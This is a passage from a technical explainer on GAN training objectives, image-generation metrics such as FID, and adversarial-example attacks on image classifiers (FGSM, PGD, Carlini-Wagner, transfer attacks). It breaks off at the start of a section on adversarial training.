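Huang and colleagues published R3GAN in January 2025, expecting its relativistic loss to prevent mode dropping and R1 and R2 to make training converge. They first tested the loss on StackedMNIST, in which each image combines three handwritten digits, one per colour channel. A digit classifier can be used to count how many of the 1,000 possible combinations a generator produces. The combinations are equally common in the data, so the KL divergence in the table measures how unevenly the generator produces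 them.

| Loss | Modes found, of 1,000 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic + R1 + R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic + R1 + R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic + R1 | Diverged | – |
| Classic + R1 | Diverged | – |

The first two rows are good evidence for pairing, since both runs were stable and used the same small network. The divergence with R1 alone is more surprising, because Huang and colleagues had extended the local convergence proof for either penalty to the relativistic loss. Changing the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent the divergence.

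The proof covers only training near the equilibrium, where real and generated images nearly coincide, so R1's penalty on real images also flattens the discriminator on generated ones. Early in training, R1 does not limit the discriminator's gradient on generated images, and that gradient exploded when training diverged. The Dirac-GAN cannot reproduce this failure because its discriminator is a straight line and so has the same slope everywhere.

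Training with R1 alone can be stable. NVIDIA's face generator StyleGAN2 uses R1, and a stripped-down version that Huang and colleagues trained on faces with R1 was also stable. Whether training stays stable early on seems to depend on the networks and the data, which the local theorem does not cover.

### What FID measures and misses

For photographs, nobody has a list of modes to count, so most comparisons use FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. The network that supplies its image features is Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which gives 2,048 of them per image. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of each set of features, the formula is

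$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated data, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

FID depends only on the means and covariances of image features. Suppose a single feature is −1 for half the real images and 1 for the other half. If the generated images' values for this feature follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the FID is 0, even though about two-thirds of those values lie between −1 and 1, where there are no real images. FID also combines image quality and variety into one number, so it cannot show which is lacking.

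The number of images also affects FID. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) simulated a generator that copies its training set exactly by comparing subsets of a face data set with the full set. FID's bias was negligible with 20,000 or more training images but dominated the score with 2,000 or fewer. With 1,000 images, a real GAN matched the simulated copier's FID. They prefer kernel inception distance (KID) for small data sets because it is unbiased by design.

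FID also favours GANs whose discriminator contains a network pretrained on ImageNet. According to earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite, ImageNet features can leak into the generator and lower its FID without making the images better as judged by human viewers. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL, which uses such a discriminator, has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a worse recall (0.47 against 0.57). Recall estimates the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

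### From StyleGAN2 to R3GAN

Huang and colleagues reached their final design in steps, starting from StyleGAN2. They trained each version on FFHQ-256, which contains 70,000 faces at 256 × 256 pixels, until the discriminator had seen 5 million real images. The generator and discriminator each had about 25 million parameters or slightly fewer.

| Version | Change | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A | StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
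| B | Remove style features and training tricks | 12.46 |
| C | Use the relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| D | Use modern residual blocks in both networks | 9.95 |
| E | Widen the blocks with grouped convolutions and inverted bottlenecks | 7.05 |

Version B drops several components, including the network that converts noise into a "style" and a feature that gives the discriminator a measure of how much the samples in a batch vary. The latter was meant to reduce mode collapse. Residual blocks add their input to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Grouped convolutions process channels in separate groups, which saves parameters that can be used to widen the layers.

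The new loss accounts for only 0.81 points of improvement, and the architecture for 4.60. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. The ablation can't confirm this, because no run combines the new architecture with the old loss.

After much longer training with tuned settings, version E reached an FID of 2.75 and a recall of 0.49, against 3.78 and 0.43 for StyleGAN2. It also covered all 1,000 modes of StackedMNIST, with a KL divergence of 0.029, while StyleGAN2 covered 940. The recall figure suggests that complete coverage of digit combinations does not carry over to faces, since about half the real face images still fell outside the generator's estimated range. Huang and colleagues did not test the design on large-scale text-to-image generation or on ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels.

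Later work has adopted the loss with modifications. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so all the scores can drift up or down together. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) adds a small penalty to keep them centred. R1 and R2 also take a lot of computation, because training has to differentiate a gradient. *Adversarial Flow Models* approximates them from small changes to the input, while *AgentGarten* (2026) computes them exactly but trains only the last part of the discriminator, on top of a frozen network.

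### When the discriminator memorizes the data

With few training images, the discriminator can learn to recognize each one. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ and found that FID improved at first and then got worse, and that this happened sooner with smaller subsets. Meanwhile, the discriminator's scores for real and generated images diverged, and real images held back from training began to score like generated ones. The generator's gradient then depended on only a few features. Without a remedy, both quality and variety were generally poor below 30,000 images.

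People usually reduce overfitting in classifiers through augmentation, training on rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of the images. In a GAN, augmenting only the real images teaches the generator to produce augmented images, such as rotated faces. Karras and colleagues instead augment every image the discriminator receives, real or generated, including during the generator's update.

The generator can still learn the right distribution if the augmentation is invertible at the level of distributions, meaning that it never makes two different distributions look the same. Blacking out a random 90% of images is invertible in this sense, since the remaining 10% still show the original distribution. Rotating every image by a random multiple of 90° is not, because a dataset of upright faces would then look the same as a dataset of sideways ones. If only 80% of upright images are given that random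 rotation, 40% end up upright and 20% in each other position, which is enough to identify the original orientation. In experiments, augmentations were unlikely to leak into the generated images as long as the probability p of each augmentation stayed below 0.8.

The best p depends on the data set and changes during training, so the method adjusts it automatically. Every four batches, it averages the sign of the discriminator's scores on training images. An average of 0 indicates no overfitting, and an average of 1 means every training image has a positive score. The target is 0.6, which corresponds to 80% positive scores. The method raises p by a small fixed amount when the average is above the target and lowers it when the average is below.

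On 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum, adaptive augmentation improved FID from 57.26 to 18.22 and KID (×1,000) from 35.66 to 2.41. On CIFAR-10, it contributed to a record FID of 2.42, down from 5.59, which suggests that even 50,000 images are few for a GAN. With 140,000 faces (the full FFHQ set and its mirror images), every kind of augmentation tested made the results worse.

R3GAN's final face model also uses these augmentations, with p rising to 0.3 on a fixed schedule, so its score of 2.75 does not come from the loss and architecture alone. Karras and colleagues found that shrinking the discriminator to limit memorization generally made the images worse and did not prevent overfitting. By Arora and colleagues' argument, a smaller discriminator may also let the generator leave out more of the data.

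## How do GAN objectives compare with other image generators today?

GANs were the leading image generators of the late 2010s. BigGAN extended them to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and StyleGAN produced realistic high-resolution faces. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol showed that a diffusion model could beat GANs on ImageNet. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists an FID of 4.59 for that diffusion model and 6.95 for BigGAN at 256 × 256 pixels. A later GAN, StyleGAN-XL, scored better than both, at 2.30, so the scores alone don't explain why most researchers left GANs. *Adversarial Flow Models* attributes the shift to unstable training and limited scalability.

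### Why diffusion models take many steps

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Flow matching is a close relative with simpler formulas. It draws a straight line between a real image x and random noise z,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,z,$$

so that t = 0 is the image and t = 1 is the noise. A point on this line moves with velocity z − x. Many lines cross at the same x_t, and a network trained with mean squared error learns their average velocity. To generate an image, the software starts at t = 1 and follows the learned velocity back to t = 0.

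A single large step fails even if the network is perfect. At t = 1 the noise carries no information about the image, so the average velocity is z − 𝔼[x]. Subtracting it from z leaves 𝔼[x], the average of the training images, whatever the noise was. If half the data are at −1 and half at 1, every sample comes out as 0. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of about 290 for a multi-step model run in one step.

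Small steps avoid the problem because the network can correct the direction as the image forms, but they are slow. A typical ImageNet model takes 250 steps and evaluates the network twice at each one, because guidance compares the predictions with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference. A GAN needs only one evaluation, and its discriminator would classify an average image as fake, so GANs kept their advantage in one-step generation.

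### One map out of infinitely many

*Adversarial Flow Models*, published in November 2025 and presented at ICML 2026, tries to make GAN training work with a standard transformer. It attributes part of the instability to the GAN loss, which doesn't specify which output the generator should produce from each noise input. For example, if the noise and the data both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the generators G(z) = z and G(z) = −z both reproduce the data distribution perfectly, as do infinitely many others that rearrange the noise without changing its distribution. The discriminator sees only the outputs, so it cannot favour one of these maps over another. According to the paper, the generator therefore keeps drifting between them during training.

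The remedy is to charge the generator for moving the noise:

$$L_{\text{ot}} = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\tfrac1n \|G(z)-z\|^2\right],$$

where n is the number of values in an output. In the bell-curve example, G(z) = z costs 0 and G(z) = −z costs 4. Brenier's theorem guarantees that, for Gaussian noise and squared distance, exactly one map to the data has the lowest cost. The noise must have as many values as the output, which here is a compressed image of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers.

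Used alone, this cost would train the generator to return the noise unchanged, so its weight has to fall during training. With a small model, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4 after 100 epochs (passes through the data), while gradually lowering it from 0.2 to 0.01 gave 8.51. Without the cost, training diverged at all three strengths of gradient penalty tested, and FID stayed above 170 after 20 epochs.

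These ablations are good evidence that the cost helps, but weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because R3GAN leaves the map just as undetermined and still trains stably with convolutional networks. The cost also keeps the first outputs about as varied as the noise, which might prevent an early collapse even if drifting between maps were harmless.

The largest standard model reached a one-step FID of 2.38. AlphaFlow, a one-step model trained in the same latent space without a discriminator, reached 2.81 with a little over half the training compute. StyleGAN-XL's FID is slightly lower, at 2.30, but it generates pixels directly, while the newer model is limited by the autoencoder that decompresses its images. Much of the newer model's low FID comes from guidance, in which the generator also trains against a separate classifier that rewards recognizable classes. With neither this classifier nor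 discriminator augmentation, the FID is 3.98.

A deeper version scored 1.94. It passes its internal state through the same 28 transformer layers four times, for 112 layers in all, before producing an image. This counts as one step but takes about as much computation as four ordinary steps, so the fair comparison is with the four-step model, which has the same number of parameters and scored 2.02.

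### A discriminator for an existing flow model

In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave up the speed advantage and used a discriminator to improve models that still generate in many steps. They object to flow matching's squared error because a finite network has to get some velocities slightly wrong, and squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they lead to an unrealistic image.

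Their discriminator D(x_t, t) assigns a number to every partly noisy image, and scores a velocity v by how fast that number changes along it:

$$s(v) = \nabla_x D(x_t,t)\cdot v + \frac{\partial D(x_t,t)}{\partial t}.$$

The discriminator learns to give real velocities a score of 1 and the generator's velocities a score of −1, while the generator is trained to raise its own score to 1. Because the score changes linearly with velocity, the average score of the real velocities at a point equals the score of their average. The target is therefore the same average velocity as in flow matching, but the network makes different errors when it can't reach that target.

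The experiment started from SiT, a flow-matching transformer that had already trained for 1,400 epochs. Ten more epochs with the discriminator lowered its FID without guidance from 8.26 to 3.63. Ten more epochs of ordinary flow matching instead gave 8.64, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. With guidance, the best FID improved from 2.06 to 1.53 and required weaker guidance than before.

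Guidance and the discriminator seem to correct some of the same errors. At the strongest guidance in the SiT comparison, the original model was slightly better (2.25 against 2.37). On JiT, a model that works directly on pixels, the discriminator halved the FID without guidance, from 7.17 to 3.57, but with guidance it lowered the FID only from 1.86 to 1.80.

### One-step generators without a discriminator

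Averaging is a problem for flow matching in one step, but there are ways around it that don't need a second player. W-Flow, the method that Han and colleagues published in May 2026, takes a batch of generated samples and computes two transport plans. One plan matches them with real samples, and the other matches them with a second batch of generated samples. For a generated sample x, let T_real(x) and T_gen(x) be the weighted averages of its matches under the two plans. The generator then trains by squared error to move x towards

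$$x + \eta\,\big(T_{\text{real}}(x) - T_{\text{gen}}(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls x towards real data, and the second pushes it away from other generated samples, which counters mode collapse. The second batch has to be fresh. When Han and colleagues reused the first batch, each sample could match itself at zero distance, and the FID of a small model rose from 7.08 to 17.57.

Huang and Zhang showed that a GAN, in effect, also shifts a batch of samples and fits the generator to the result. W-Flow computes the shift from transport plans instead of from the discriminator's gradient. Stanczuk and colleagues got blurry images with a smoothed transport distance and attributed the blur to comparing images pixel by pixel. W-Flow applies such a distance to features from a pretrained network and produces sharper images, which is consistent with their explanation.

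W-Flow's one-step FID is 1.29, compared with 2.38 for the adversarial flow model. Both generators produce 256 × 256 ImageNet images in the latent space of the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, both have about 675 million parameters, neither copies a teacher, and both scores use 50,000 samples. However, W-Flow uses pretrained features, while the adversarial flow model's discriminator learns from scratch. The adversarial flow model reached its best score after 125 epochs, while a smaller W-Flow model reached 1.55 after 384 epochs and 1.35 after 1,280. The result shows that a one-step generator can do very well without a discriminator, but not that the transport loss would beat a GAN that had the same features.

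FID is also becoming unreliable at this level. Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimize FID directly. Their method estimates the feature statistics from a large pool of recent samples, or from a running average, but computes gradients only for the current batch. A one-step generator trained this way reached an FID of 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, so the generated images score better than real ones, although the two are still easy to tell apart. They also averaged the distance over six feature networks, scaled so that the validation photographs score 1, and their best model scored 1.89 on this measure.

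*Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using fourteen networks and a different distance measure. On its scale, real images score 1 and the best earlier generator scores about 2.05. The paper's own one-step model, also trained without a discriminator, scores 1.30.

Lin and colleagues argue that the network that evaluates a generator's images should be trained alongside the generator, which can learn to exploit any fixed feature network. *AdvFD* (2026) does this for the Fréchet loss by adding a learned feature space to the fixed ones, which brings back a maximizing player.

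### Distilling a slow model into a fast one

Discriminators are now common in distillation, which trains a fast student model to reproduce the results of a slow teacher. A student that generates images in only a few steps cannot copy every output exactly, and training it by regression makes it blur what it cannot copy. A discriminator penalizes only unrealistic outputs, so the student doesn't have to match the teacher image by image.

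Xu and Wang (2026) keep the two kinds of training separate in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*. Their student first learns by squared error to reproduce selected points on the teacher's path from noise to image. They then drop the teacher and train the student against a discriminator on real images, with an added classification loss. For a three-step student, the second stage lowered FID from 5.23 to 1.11. That student's recall, 0.69, was the highest of the models they list, so there is no sign that the discriminator caused mode collapse.

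The discriminator judges images using features from a frozen network. When both the student and the discriminator used features from an ordinary flow-matching model, the second stage brought no improvement and FID stayed above 8. FID fell to 1.21 when only the discriminator's network was replaced, with one trained to align with pretrained visual features. This makes it more likely that features explain part of W-Flow's lead over the adversarial flow model. With a single step, Xu and Wang's student scored 1.47, much closer to W-Flow's 1.29 than the adversarial flow model came, though it had a teacher's help.

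| One-step generator, ImageNet at 256 pixels | Discriminator | Separately trained networks used in training | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | Yes | Pretrained image features | 2.30 |
| Adversarial flow model, 28 layers | Yes | Classifier | 2.38 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | Yes | Classifier | 1.94 |
| Xu and Wang's student | Yes | Teacher and pretrained features | 1.47 |
| W-Flow | No | Pretrained features | 1.29 |
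| Direct FID training | No | The network that computes FID | 0.72 |

*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trains a text-to-image student with a GAN loss and without any regression. The student starts with the weights of SDXL, a large diffusion model, but its training makes no further use of SDXL. On 10,000 captions from the COCO photograph collection, the one-step student had an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for SDXL with its full number of steps. These figures are not comparable with those for ImageNet. The gain may be mostly in resemblance to real photographs, because PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer, gave the two almost equal scores, 22.13 and 22.11, and gave higher scores to several rival students with much worse FIDs.

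Changes to the discriminator made this possible at scale. Li and colleagues used a transformer instead of a small convolutional network to judge pretrained image features, which improved FID from 19.02 to 14.54. Training collapsed with an ordinary transformer, so they limited how sharply the discriminator's scores can change with the input.

The features' channels are randomly mixed before they reach the discriminator. Earlier methods chose this mixing once and kept it fixed. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator clearly separated real from generated images with the mixing it was trained on, but could hardly separate them with a new one. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps improved FID from 14.54 to 12.08.

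The last change is to the R1 penalty. The discriminator gives many scores per image, and R1 usually penalizes the slope of their average. If one score has a slope of 3 and another a slope of −3, the average is flat and the penalty is zero. Averaging the squared slopes instead gives 9. With this penalty, FID fell further, to 11.03.

### GAN losses inside autoencoders

Many generators that don't use a discriminator still depend on one indirectly. They produce compressed codes, which an autoencoder's decoder turns into pixels. The Stable Diffusion decoder, for example, has to turn 4,096 numbers into 196,608. Many detailed images fit the same code, and a decoder that minimizes pixel error blurs them together. A discriminator penalizes this blur. Rombach and colleagues trained the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder partly with a GAN loss, so W-Flow's images are also sharper partly because of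 one.

*GEAR* (2026) trains an autoencoder together with the generator that uses it. In an ablation, removing the GAN loss raised the FID of reconstructed images from 1.640 to 5.857 and that of newly generated images from 10.630 to 16.353.

*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) uses a typical recipe that combines pixel error, a perceptual loss, which compares images in a network's feature space, and a small discriminator that scores patches instead of whole images. Training includes the discriminator from the first of 670,000 steps.

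A generator may produce codes that fall between those of real images, and a decoder that reconstructs real images well may still decode these codes poorly. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) therefore applies a discriminator to images decoded from interpolated codes. Adding only this discriminator to an existing autoencoder's losses lowered the FID of generated images to 9.71. A version that adds further losses and retrains the decoder while keeping the existing encoder reached 8.56.

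## How are worst-case inputs found?

The search that adversarial training uses to find damaging inputs needs only a model and a loss function, so it can also be used to attack a trained model.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier give an image x a wrong label l of their choice. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimized

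$$c\,\|r\| + L(x+r,\, l)$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. L(x + r, l) is low when the network favours the label l. They adjusted c to find the smallest change that still produced that label. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered within a stated limit so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues managed to produce one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, a typical change of 0.0065 per value, less than 2 of the 255 levels, was enough to turn varied images into an "ostrich".

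Random noise lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel lowered accuracy to 0%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but accuracy was 51%.

### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets so small that random sampling misses them, even though there is one near almost every image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that networks behave almost linearly and images have many pixels.

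A linear model gives an input x the score w·x, the sum of each entry times its weight. Adding a change δ to x changes the score by w·δ. If every entry of δ is ε times the sign of the matching weight, all the terms in w·δ are positive. If x has n entries and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score rises by εmn, but no single entry changes by more than ε, however large n is.

For example, if m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score can rise by 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by 47 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, these random changes typically move the score by εm√n, which is 0.017 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one.

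Deep networks are nonlinear, but many of their components are close to linear. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for instance, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose such components because they make training easier.

### FGSM: one step along a straight line

If the loss is nearly linear around x, a single gradient is enough to find a good attack. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the model's weights held fixed. Then

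$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta.$$

The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes g·δ largest. An ℓ∞ budget limits each entry separately, so the best choice is to move every entry by the full ε in the direction of its own slope. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of δ, and the best choice is to point δ along the gradient itself:

$$\delta_\infty = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

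Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Adding ε·sign(g) to the input raises the linearized loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values in g, and adding εg/‖g‖₂ raises it by ε‖g‖₂. Either attack takes one pass of backpropagation, after which the software clips the perturbed image to valid pixel values.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 1) and assigns an input to the positive class if its score is above zero. The input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) belongs to that class and scores 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack moves each entry against the sign of its weight.

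| Attack, ε = 0.25 | Altered input | Fall in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.25, 0.45, −0.15) | 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 1 | −0.1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.296, 0.302, −0.002) | 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61 | 0.29 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack changes the answer, because its step is longer in straight-line distance than the ℓ2 step (0.43 against 0.25). The example assumes inputs can be negative. If the inputs were pixel values, clipping the third entry to 0 would leave a score of 0.05, and the ℓ∞ attack would fail too.

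FGSM is exactly the best ℓ∞ attack on linear and logistic regression, as Haldar and Song (2023) also derive in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their main evidence for the linear explanation was that such a crude approximation worked on a deep network.

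### PGD: many small steps

FGSM can fail when the loss curves. Take an input with a single value and the loss

$$L(\delta) = 4\delta - 10\delta^2, \qquad |\delta| \le 0.5.$$

For the loss 4δ − 10δ², the slope at δ = 0 is 4, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.5. The loss there is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which is lower than the starting value of 0. An attack that moves by 0.1 and then measures the slope again reaches a loss of 0.3 at δ = 0.1 and 0.4 at δ = 0.2. The slope there is 4 − 20 × 0.2 = 0, so the attack stops at the maximum.

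Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this for all the input values together. Despite its name, it climbs the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, the steps are:

1. Choose a random starting change δ, with each entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Project back into the allowed set by clipping every entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and every entry of x + δ to the valid pixel range.
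5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points and keep the altered input with the highest loss.

For an ℓ2 budget, step 3 follows g/‖g‖₂ instead, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

PGD grew out of the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, described in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). That method starts from the unaltered image and moves each pixel value by one level per step. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements it as PGD without the random start. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that on ImageNet, the error rate under FGSM stayed at about 63–69% as the budget grew from 2 to 32 levels, whereas an iterative attack caused errors on more than 99% of images.

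Random starts help because the loss can have many local maxima, and an attack that always starts at x tends to end at the same one. Haldar and Song note that an idealized attack with infinitely small steps can also stop where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead uphill. Mądry and colleagues' results show how much the extra search can matter for an adversarially trained MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.8% and a budget of ε = 0.3.

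| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The step size also matters. In the one-value example, steps of 0.15 would jump back and forth between δ = 0.15 and δ = 0.30 and never reach the maximum. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), Croce and Hein identified the fixed step size as one of the main weaknesses of earlier attacks and proposed a version of PGD with an adaptive step size.

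### The Carlini-Wagner loss and targeted attacks

A search can also fail because its loss gives too little gradient. A classifier computes a logit Zᵢ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^(Zᵢ)/Σⱼe^(Zⱼ). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the correct class, and its derivative with respect to that class's logit is −(1 − p). If there are two classes and the correct logit is 20 above the other, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small value alone is not a problem. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit becomes zero.

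Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by working with the logits directly. Their attack is targeted at a wrong class t, and it minimizes

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. With logits of 8, 3 and 1 and the third class as the target, f is 7, and it falls to 0 when the target's logit equals the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f stops falling there. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which produces a more confident mistake. An untargeted attack can instead maximize the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to maximize a loss of this kind. On their CIFAR-10 network, this attack left accuracy one percentage point higher than their strongest cross-entropy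 attack did.

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest successful change instead of fixing a limit on its size. Their ℓ2 attack minimizes ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), and a binary search finds the smallest c that works. To keep pixels valid, they optimize a variable v and set each altered pixel to ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. They compared seven choices of the objective f on MNIST with random target classes. The logit difference always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with an average change of 4.35. Three objectives that used probabilities without a logarithm failed on about half the images. The target's probability is almost flat near the original image, so one of these objectives needed an average c of about a million for the optimizer to move away from that image. This c was far too large once the probability began to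 rise.

Any gradient attack can target a chosen class by lowering the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. On ImageNet, untargeted attacks often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, so Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Some targets require much larger changes to the image than others. In the MNIST comparison, the average change was 1.94 for each image's easiest wrong class and 6.03 for its hardest.

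### Attacks without the model's gradients

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can estimate the gradient. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two losses. One full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries this way. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes both this kind of gradient-free optimization and transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples for a different model and tries them on the target.

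Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that some adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in another. When they enlarged the changes to a typical size of 0.1, a network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of the examples. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of 2.7%.

The attacker can make transfer more likely by making the substitute resemble the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and trained a logistic regression on the answers. Adversarial examples for this substitute fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Adversarial examples also transfer to models that have no gradient. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits that Papernot and colleagues had altered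 to fool a logistic regression.

On ImageNet, adversarial examples needed larger changes to transfer between networks. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five networks on 100 images. Untargeted examples optimized for one network left the others with 5–39% accuracy, but the typical change was about 23 levels per value. Changes of less than 2 levels could fool the network they were made for, but transferred poorly. Targeted examples almost never produced the chosen label on another network until Liu and colleagues optimized each image against several networks together.

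Transfer attacks depend heavily on the substitute model. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy lowered accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, while examples made on a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. *Guessing Smart* (2018) warns that transfer attacks may fail completely once a defender reduces transferability.

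### Why would two models share adversarial examples?

In the linear account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, because any large enough change that points roughly along the gradient will work. Broad regions are more likely to overlap between networks than tiny pockets that depend on the details of one network. Models that learn the same task also end up with similar weights, which *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates with two logistic regressions trained on different sets of 3s and 7s. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the classifier, although the camera had altered the exact pixel values, which also fits broad regions better than tiny pockets.

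Similar weights do not fully explain why an input that fools one network can fool another. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, even though their class boundaries lined up well. A small step along one network's gradient therefore has little effect on another network, but a longer step may cross both boundaries, which would explain why transfer needed such large changes. A later explanation is that different networks learn the same fragile but predictive patterns in the data.

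Strict linearity is also false. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks and found that they switched between linear pieces more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. However, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible if the logit has many small bends along the path but a steady overall trend. FGSM needs only the trend, and PGD can adjust to the bends because it recomputes the gradient.

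### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that input. A failed attack proves much less, since whatever change δ′ it finds,

$$L(x+\delta') \;\le\; \max_{\delta\ \text{allowed}} L(x+\delta).$$

The attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which may be far higher. In the one-value example, FGSM gives a bound of −0.5, while the maximum is 0.4. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

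Failed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as they did with defensive distillation. This defence trains a second network to reproduce softened probabilities from a first one, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then devised attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence also transferred to the distilled network.

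PGD is a stronger test than those earlier attacks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst-case input either. Mądry and colleagues found that many random starts led to similar losses, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist. Different attacks can also succeed on different images, which is one reason AutoAttack, a standard test, combines four of them. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools it on images 41 to 90. The model's robust accuracy appears to be 50% when tested with either attack alone, but it is only 10% when tested with both.

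## How does adversarial training work, and how can it go wrong?

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

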